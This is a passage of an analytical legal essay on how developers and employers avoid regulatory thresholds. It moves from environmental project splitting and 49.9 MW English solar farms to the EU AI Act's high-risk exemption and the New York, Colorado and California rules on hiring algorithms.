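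Ireland's old forestry rule, by contrast, was one an official could apply with a map and a planting register, but landowners could get around each of its conditions. They could apply through a relative, leave a strip of land between two plantations, or wait three years. A flexible test closes these gaps, but a developer may not know whether the neighbour's project counts until an authority or a court has looked at both.

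### Segmentation in US law

American lawyers call the same practice segmentation. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. If an agency expects no significant effect, it can write a much shorter document. A pipeline split into sections that each have modest effects could therefore go ahead without any impact statement.

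In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations against splitting projects. They said an agency could not avoid a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts", and they required it to study "connected actions" in one impact statement. Judges usually asked whether each part had independent utility, meaning it would be worth building even if the other parts were never built.

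In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had assessed a logging road separately from the timber sales it would serve. A federal appeals court required the agency to consider them together, because the road's only purpose was to reach the timber and loggers had no other way to get there. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), another appeals court found that the federal energy regulator was wrong to review one of four upgrades to the same pipeline separately from the other three, because the four were physically connected and the company was building them in quick succession.

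Two events in 2025 weakened this doctrine. In February, following an executive order by President Trump, the Council published a rule that withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the definition of connected actions and the ban on breaking projects into parts. The rule took effect in April. That leaves the statute, the earlier court decisions, and whatever procedures each agency adopts.

Then in May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal rail regulator had written an impact statement of about 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the regulator had said too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time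 or place, and that courts should accept where the agency draws the line if its choice falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

The ruling did not abolish the rule against segmentation, since nobody had split the Utah railway, but it does make the rule harder to enforce. A group objecting to a divided pipeline could once cite a binding definition of connected actions. Now it has to persuade a judge that the agency's view of the project was unreasonable. A challenge to obvious splitting, as with the logging road, should still succeed. Less obvious cases depend much more on the agency's judgment, and the agency may itself want the project to go ahead quickly.

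### Solar farms of 49.9 megawatts

Lawsuits prove that splitting occurs but give little evidence of how often developers choose a size to suit a threshold. English solar farms provide some data on this. From 2008, the law treated any solar farm above 50 megawatts (MW) as a nationally significant infrastructure project, which needs consent from a government minister. Local councils decided on smaller ones.

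*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024), from the trade body Solar Energy UK, counted 174 solar farms in England, built or in the pipeline, at exactly 49.9 MW and none between 50 and 99.9 MW. The magazine IPE Real Assets examined 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects from 2010 to 2024 that had won permission or were awaiting a decision. Only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW. Economists usually need to fit a curve to detect bunching, but here the gap above 50 MW is visible in the raw counts.

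National consent is much slower and more expensive than a council's approval. Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), a paper by two consultancies that sell advice on such applications, puts the usual cost of national consent at £750,000 to £2 million for a farm just above 50 MW. A council would charge a planning fee of about £183,000 for the same farm, but that excludes the cost of preparing the application. National consent took three to four and a half years, against 12 to 18 months for a council's approval, or 18 to 30 months if the council refused and the developer won on appeal.

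Under this notch, a developer with a 75 MW grid connection could either build 49.9 MW and waste a third of the connection, or go through the national process for a farm too small to justify the expense. Much of the response was therefore a real change in what developers built. Lord Hunt, then an energy minister, complained that projects were "artificially capping their capacity" and so using land and grid connections inefficiently, according to Hansard's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025). Some of the response may be a matter of measurement. Government policy measures capacity at the inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, so a 49.9 MW farm can have panels with a higher combined rating.

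The limit determined who approved a solar farm, and whether the farm needed an EIA was a separate question, so none of this is direct evidence about avoiding an assessment. In March 2026, for example, the planning authority in Melton, Leicestershire, screened a proposed 99.9 MW farm and decided that it did not need an EIA. The Scottish Government also keeps the two questions separate. Scotland's 50 MW limit determines whether ministers or the planning authority rule on an onshore power station, and the Scottish Government (2025) examined the effects of raising it. The table separates the two kinds of limit.

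| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| EU: 3,000 production pigs or 85,000 broilers | An assessment is compulsory |
| EU: 15 km of power line at 220 kV or more | An assessment is compulsory |
| Ireland in the 1990s: 70 hectares of new forest | An assessment is compulsory |
| Madrid region: work on 5 km of existing road | An assessment is compulsory |
| England: 50 MW of solar, now 100 MW | A minister decides instead of the council |
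| Scotland: 50 MW for an onshore power station | Scottish ministers decide instead of the planning authority |

The solar figures are still relevant to assessment triggers because developers were responding to extra cost and delay, and an EIA brings both. How strongly developers respond to an EIA limit will depend on how much cost and delay the EIA adds compared with the solar case.

Evidence on other kinds of project is thinner. Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key reported in 2011 that some US pig farms seemed to stay below the herd size at which stricter federal water pollution rules applied. That limit, too, concerned pollution control rather than an assessment. There is no comparable evidence from onshore wind in England for the past decade, because planning policy almost stopped new wind farms there from 2015. Lord Hunt told the Lords that developers had won consent for and completed only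 40 MW since then.

The government responded to the pile-up by raising the limit. It first proposed 150 MW, then settled on 100 MW, which took effect on 31 December 2025 (Mills & Reeve, *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW*, 2026). The official impact assessment listed more efficient site sizes as an expected benefit but put no monetary value on it. In its official review of that assessment, *The Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generating Stations) Order 2025* (2025), the Regulatory Policy Committee asked for more clarity on whether councils had the staff and expertise to handle the additional applications.

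Frankham X Alpaca Communications list seven early projects under the new limit. Two are 55 and 60 MW, sizes that the old rule had made uneconomic, and the other five are between 98 and 100 MW. Seven projects are too few to measure clustering just below the limit, and two of the five began in the national process before switching to the local one. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if the government had raised the limit without reducing the jump in requirements for projects that exceed it.

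The law firm TLT noted in its *infrastructure planning blog an energy round up* that the draft order for the new rules referred to capacity from "wind or solar". It was unclear whether a site with 80 MW of each would count as one 160 MW project, which would need a minister's consent, or as two projects below the limit. The UK government can still direct a project below the limit into the national process.

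### The cost of adding projects up

A rule on cumulative effects requires someone to know what else is happening nearby. Ireland now addresses this by requiring the authority to carry out at least a preliminary examination of every project of a listed type that falls below the size limits, according to its Department of Housing. This makes splitting less attractive, because smaller projects no longer escape notice. But officials also have to examine many harmless projects, which is work that thresholds are supposed to spare them.

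Small developers bear some of the cost too. Ireland argued in the 1999 case that assessing very small areas of bog would end traditional turf-cutting, because an assessment would cost more than the turf could earn. The EU's method of adding up computing power over an AI model's lifecycle can at least start from one company's records, but an environmental authority may have to piece together the plans of unrelated landowners, some of whom have not yet applied. Council leaders in Suffolk described this problem to Lord Hunt, saying that different energy companies bring separate, conflicting applications and the council has to deal with both the conflicts and the accumulation.

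Counting neighbouring projects together may also be unfair to the last applicant. Suppose a river can absorb the runoff from 100 hectares of new forest, and four neighbours each want to plant 30. The authority approves the first three without an assessment because 90 hectares are still tolerable. The fourth landowner asks for the same 30 hectares, but this would bring the total to 120. That landowner now has to pay for an assessment of the combined effect, using information about other people's land, and may have to plant less.

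Annex III adds to the problem by directing authorities to "existing and/or approved" projects, so they need not count neighbouring applications that are still waiting for a decision. Landowners who expect the river to reach its limit have a reason to apply early, because later projects will be considered together with those already approved. If all four applied on the same day, an authority that followed only this wording might not add their effects together, although objectors could still rely on the Court's rule on splitting.

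One way to spread the cost is to study an area before individual developers apply. Lord Hunt pointed to a strategic energy plan for Great Britain, meant to identify how much new infrastructure would be suitable and where, on land and at sea. The public body that draws up such a plan can examine the combined effect of the projects once. But it has to guess which projects will come forward, and it pays for the work even if they never do.

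## The EU AI Act's high-risk list and its self-assessed exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the company makes the first decision about whether an assessment is required, as it does under the GDPR but not under environmental law. That company is normally the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". The provider of a high-risk system has to identify the foreseeable dangers, test the system before release and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. In practice both duties depend on the provider's classification, so a provider that decides its system isn't high-risk may spare its customers an assessment too. General-purpose models, which have many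 uses, are covered by separate rules based on training compute.

### Two routes into the category

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of Article 6, which contains the test for high-risk systems. Under the first route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to check the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

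The second route is Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, the employment area covers systems that select job applicants, but not systems that book rooms for their interviews.

The list sets no minimum size. A tool that screens 30 applicants is as high-risk as one that screens three million, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by staying just under a threshold. It can still redefine its product to fall outside the list. For example, Annex III covers software that judges the creditworthiness of people, but not software that judges only companies. A vendor that sells only to business lenders may be describing its product honestly, but it is harder to check the purpose of a product that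 could assess both people and companies.

### Who decides what a system is for

Both routes depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as falling outside that purpose. A provider can therefore influence how its system is classified through what it writes in those documents.

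The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to limit that control. If a vendor presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions are not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed tools and warns that it "may set a high bar", because many suppliers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

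Even if a vendor sincerely excludes hiring everywhere it describes its software, customers may still use the software to hire. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer with no access to the training data would then be responsible for a risk assessment that the vendor could have done more easily. The original vendor normally has to help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The exclusion can therefore spare the vendor both the provider's duties and the duty to help the customer meet them.

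### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a purpose listed in Annex III from high-risk classification if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system needs to meet only one of four conditions to qualify. The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, and its draft guidelines give examples of each.

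The first exemption covers software that performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for or finding duplicate documents in a visa file. Software that scores the visa documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because it evaluates them.

A system may also improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing the wording of a decision or pointing out contradictions in it. Proposing a substantially different answer doesn't count as improvement, because it replaces the person's work.

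The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, such as one a school uses to check whether a teacher's grading has become inconsistent. The human assessment must already be complete, and the system must not be meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. This is the most generous of the four conditions because the comparison may lead a person to change the original decision.

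The last exemption covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing or searching files before someone assesses them. A program can qualify if it gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends whether to grant a particular applicant's benefit, because that recommendation is already part of the assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if no one draws conclusions about them from the grouping.

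### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for 10 nursing jobs. A vendor's software reads the CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for likely performance, and ranks the applicants for the recruiter. In its first brochure, the vendor writes that the software "selects the candidates to interview". Selecting candidates is plainly a listed use, and nothing in Article 6(3) exempts it.

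The vendor's lawyer then changes the brochure to "prepares the recruiter's decision". The software stays the same, and a person now formally approves every interview. The table shows how the vendor might defend the new description.

| Clause | The vendor's argument | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: recruitment | A recruiter makes the final choice | Human involvement does not change what the tool is for |
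| Narrow procedural task | The software only puts files in order | The order reflects a judgement of each applicant |
| Improving completed work | It makes the recruiter's work better | The recruiter has not assessed anyone yet |
| Detecting patterns | It compares applicants with past hires | There is no finished assessment to compare |
| Preparatory task | The ranking comes before the decision | A score evaluates the individual case |
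| Profiling override | It analyses documents, not people | It uses personal data to predict performance at work |

The vendor's best argument is the preparatory exemption, because the ranking comes before the recruiter's decision. The Commission's view that an individual evaluation can't be preparatory appears only in non-binding guidelines, so a court could disagree. But the profiling override is in the Act itself, and it makes the tool high-risk however a court interprets "preparatory". Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, likewise lists a tool that scores or shortlists candidates as high-risk under the draft, and a checker for discriminatory words in job advertisements as exempt or not high-risk.

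To qualify for the exemption, the vendor would have to change the software as well as the brochure. It could remove the score and sell software that copies each applicant's qualifications and years of experience into a table. Turning unstructured text into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. The recruiter could then sort the table by experience and interview the top 20. Some of the 400 applicants would still miss out on an interview in much the same way as before, but the recruiter would now decide what matters.

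A vendor can also split a system into modules and claim an exemption for each. For example, one module extracts the data, a second compares it with the job description and a third sorts the results. The Commission's draft guidelines treat the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together. It is less clear who must do the assessment if a hospital buys the three modules from three vendors and connects them itself. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

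Search software is harder still to classify. Suppose a recruiter types "experienced night-shift nurse" into a tool sold for finding any kind of document, and it returns CVs in order of relevance. The Act's preamble gives searching as an example of a preparatory task, but here the search produces a ranked list of people. Whether this amounts to profiling depends partly on whether the tool matches words or infers who would do the job well, and an outsider may be unable to tell which it does.

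### Where the exemption came from

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no exemption. Any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, including a program that only converted scanned CVs into text. In December 2022 the Council of the EU suggested exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed instead that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider who believed its system did not would have to notify a regulator, which would have three months to object.

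In the negotiations that autumn, the two sides moved to a list of conditions that providers would apply themselves. The Parliament's own legal service objected that the conditions were at odds with the law's aim and with legal certainty, the news outlet Euractiv reported in October 2023. A system could perform a narrow task and still be dangerous, while a harmless system might meet none of the conditions. More than a hundred civil society groups had already called letting developers exempt themselves a loophole.

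The lawyers' first point is still persuasive. Under the Commission's reading, a provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't have to assess separately whether its system is dangerous. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that "certain risks might remain", and it interprets the conditions narrowly to keep those risks small.

Still, there is a good case for some exemption. A duplicate finder in a university admissions office carries little risk, and a full risk-management system could well cost more than the software. Regulators also have limited time, and having to review many files about document converters would leave them less time for tools that reject people. The objection applies more strongly to self-assessment than to the exemption itself. The Parliament's notification procedure would have partly addressed it, but would have given regulators more work.

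### How many systems are high-risk?

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, made the best-known attempt to classify real systems in March 2023. Its researchers reviewed 106 AI systems used in company functions such as production, marketing and human resources. They found that 18 per cent were high-risk and 42 per cent were not, and they could not classify the other 40 per cent. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

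The true share of high-risk systems in this sample was therefore between 18 and 58 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear cases were high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5 to 15 per cent in its impact assessment. If companies classified every unclear system as not high-risk, the requirements would apply to fewer than a third as many systems as if they classified them all as high-risk.

In another study from 2023, Hauer, Krafft and Zweig classified AI products and projects listed on a German platform and estimated that the Act would regulate about 30 per cent of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the other study's because it also includes systems with lighter duties. They too found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. Neither sample was representative, and both studies used drafts that predated the final exemption. The exemption may have moved some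 of the unclear systems out of the high-risk category, or it may only have added another test that companies are unsure how to apply.

These studies measure how ambiguous the rules are, not whether providers avoid them. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so there is no record of how providers use the exemption.

### Checks on a provider's own answer

A provider that exempts a listed system must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and hand it over if a national authority asks. Article 49 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database, most of which is public. An authority that doubts the classification can evaluate the system and require the provider to bring it into compliance. A provider that misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements also faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever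 is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The words "in order to" make that fine harder to impose, because the authority has to show what the provider was trying to do. A provider with a plausible memo about "preparatory tasks" can say it made an honest mistake. In environmental cases, the European Court of Justice did not ask whether a government had meant to split a project.

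In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempted systems. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps registration, which its preamble calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not high-risk or name the member states where it is available. They still have to describe the system's purpose and state which of the four conditions they rely on. A journalist or rejected applicant will therefore be able to see that a vendor claimed the preparatory exemption, but not the vendor's reasoning.

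The register has a larger gap, because it covers only providers that accept that their system has a listed use and then claim an exemption. A provider that describes its ranking tool as general document search, and so outside Annex III, has nothing to register and no assessment to document under Article 6(4). Registration may therefore push a provider with a weak case to make the bolder claim that its system is outside Annex III, since that leaves less evidence.

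The Commission may later add or modify conditions for the exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that listed systems are harmless. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. The register could supply some of that evidence, but without the summaries, officials will have to request the reasons case by case.

### New dates and unfinished guidelines

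The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. Only one had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

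The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar non-safety functions no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Industrial machinery moved to its own safety law, which is to receive equivalent AI requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, calls the package's changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time.

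The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version, which does not appear to have come out by early December. The aggregation rule for split systems and the strict reading of "preparatory" could still change.

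The delay gives companies another threshold to plan around, the date the rules start. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus makes clear that one unit is enough to exempt the whole model. If the nursing vendor sells its ranking software to a single private hospital in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For other systems, a vendor has a reason to release early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the ranking fairer.

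## New York City's hiring law and tests of how much a tool decides

The EU's exemption for AI that does not materially influence a decision will not apply before December 2027. New York City has used a similar test since July 2023, so there is already some evidence of how employers respond to one. Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has made information about the audit public and notified candidates.

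The audit is much narrower than a DPIA or an environmental assessment. An independent auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. If the tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under this law an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

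### "Substantially assist or replace"

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase from the statute that Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to three situations. The employer must do one of the following with the tool's score, ranking or other "simplified output":

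- rely on it alone, with no other factors considered;
- give it more weight than any other criterion;
- use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

In ordinary English, a tool can substantially assist a decision without being the biggest factor in it, so the rule covers less than the statute seems to. The first draft, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, published in September 2022, already had this gap. The law firm Proskauer soon told employers, in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law*, that a tool was probably not covered unless its output was the only factor or the most significant one.

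The third part of the definition was broader in the September draft, which covered cases where an employer used the output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. In December, DCWP's second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) dropped "or modify". The department said it changed the definition "to ensure it is focused" after comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups.

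The words "or modify" in the September draft would have closed much of the gap. Suppose a recruiter gives an applicant 6 out of 10, sees a high score from the software and raises the rating to 8. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but hasn't clearly overruled it. The September draft would have required an audit of the software, but the December draft, which dropped those words, arguably would not.

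The final rule of April 2023 kept the three parts of the definition as they stood in December but counted more techniques as machine learning or AI. Both drafts had covered only software that developers refined with separate training and test data or a similar method, and the department removed that condition. Compared with the first draft, the final rule covers more kinds of software but fewer ways of using it.

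### A weight of 49 per cent

Suppose a bank ranks job applicants by combining a software score with a recruiter's rating, both out of 100. The software score makes up 51 per cent of the total, more than the recruiter's rating, so the bank needs an audit. The bank then lowers the score's weight to 49 per cent, so that the recruiter's rating counts for more.

| Applicant | Software score | Recruiter's rating | Total with software at 51% | Total with software at 49% |
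|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| B | 70 | 74 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| C | 50 | 77 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| D | 30 | 80 | 54.5 | 55.5 |

The final ranking is still the software's, which is the exact reverse of the recruiter's. The software's ratings differ by 60 points and the recruiter's by only 10, so the software's ratings determine the order even though they have the smaller weight. But on its face the rule no longer requires an audit. The bank gives up almost nothing to avoid it, unlike a solar developer, who gives up capacity by staying below 50 MW.

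The bank could also split the software's score. If the software produced one score for skills and another for "culture fit", each worth 30 per cent of the total, and the recruiter's rating was worth 40 per cent, the software would supply 60 per cent of the total, but neither of its scores would outweigh the recruiter's rating. The rule does not specify whether such scores should be added together.

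The rule doesn't define "weighted", so DCWP could reply that the word means actual influence, regardless of the weights in the formula. To make that case, it would need the bank's formula and ratings, which the bank has no duty to publish.

The manoeuvre works less well when software rejects people before anyone has read their applications. One of DCWP's examples requires an audit for a tool that screens CVs at an early stage, even though people make the final choice. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, argued that if a tool leaves only 30 CVs for people to review, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to exclude the rest. To be safe, the bank's recruiter would have to rate every applicant, which would take about 33 hours for 400 people at five minutes each.

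Paul White, who audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the final rule came out because they believed they had enough human involvement to fall outside the law. White attributed this to a change in the definition that April, but the wording about how much weight a tool's output is given had been in both drafts. Another lawyer had heard employers discuss whether to stop using AI tools for New York jobs, but did not know whether any had.

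These accounts are second-hand and don't show what the companies changed. Some may have reduced the tool's role, and others may only have described it differently. A company that had never relied much on its tool could truthfully have given the same explanation.

### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, was an attempt to measure compliance from the outside. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of 511. Most employers on the list had recently hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships.

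The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, the figures were 14 and 12. The researchers' original list included employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The study found nothing for 95 per cent of employers, and it gives seven possible reasons, which differ in what they imply about the employer. The figure therefore doesn't show that all of those employers broke the law.

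| Possible explanation | Is the employer complying? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | Yes |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Yes, if it is right |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Yes as to the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has never heard of the law | No, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the tool |
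| It has an audit but keeps the results private | No |
| It has published the documents where they are hard to find | Doubtful, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

An outsider sees the same blank result in all seven cases. The study calls this null compliance, because researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean that 90 per cent complied. If 200 did, the rate would be 9 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight each employer gives it, so two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit.

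The researchers also had the non-profit Consumer Reports write to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. It avoided the audit by changing how it hired there.

Even a company that accepts it needs an audit has a reason to hide the result. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published figures could cost far more. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

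A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. This larger count lacks the same denominator.

*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer claims to use it. The bank would then need an audit whatever weight it gave the scores. Outsiders could check whether a system meets this test, but the drawback is that an employer that buys a scoring tool and hardly looks at the scores would also need an audit. The study also suggests collecting audit reports centrally.

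### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that prepares bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

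DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had published its results. DCWP had taken the 32 from lists of companies with published audits, so both reviews examined employers that had accepted that the law applied to them. Neither measured how many other employers had wrongly decided that it did not.

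The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because applicants can complain only if they know that a tool was involved and how much it counted. The point about resources has more support, since DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

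DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, help from the city's technology office and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. *Null Compliance* had said that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department may do so and rarely does.

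The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has since brought a more aggressive approach, more money and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The department could use the extra staff to request scoring formulas from a random sample of employers that publish nothing, much as data protection regulators could use random sampling to find missing DPIAs.

### Colorado keeps a trigger and drops the assessment

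Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 set a broader test. It covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan. A factor was substantial if it came from an AI system, helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The bank's score would have met that test at 51, 49 or 20 per cent. Organisations that used such systems would have had to complete annual impact assessments.

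Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state delayed it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department intervened (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), legislators repealed and replaced the Act in response to complaints from the federal government and industry. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

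To be covered by the new law, a tool must "materially influence" a decision. The law firm ZwillGen says this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It considers this somewhat narrower than the old test. The bank's score would normally still qualify, because it changes the ranking. But before launch, a company can judge only whether a tool is capable of altering decisions, because its actual effect depends on what happens in use. An employer could argue that its recruiters would have rejected the same people anyway.

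Colorado changed the consequences of meeting the test much more than the test itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws and lists no replacement for the old impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Companies must still make disclosures and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The notch is now smaller, so companies gain less by avoiding the trigger, but the law no longer produces any assessments.

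### California moves from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) kept the risk assessment requirement but narrowed what triggers it. Its regulations require a business to assess the risks before it uses "automated decisionmaking technology" for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Successive versions of the regulations defined that technology by its effect on human decision-making.

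| Version | What the technology must do |
|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | Make or execute a decision, or "facilitate" human decision-making |
| November 2024 draft | Execute a decision, or replace or "substantially facilitate" human decision-making |
| Final text, July 2025 | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making |

The software company Syrenis reproduces the first wording, and Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* gives the second. The decisive change came in amendments that followed a board meeting on 1 May 2025, according to Reed and Favagehi of the law firm Paul Hastings. The National Law Review reports that industry groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom had opposed the earlier text. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* says Newsom urged the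 agency not to stifle the AI industry.

One submission in the CPPA's file of public comments also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the legislature had authorised rules only on automated decisions, so the agency could not regulate a person's decision merely because software had helped. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would exclude a great deal of hiring software, since most of it produces scores for people to use.

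The board unanimously approved the final text on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. Under that text, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making only if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

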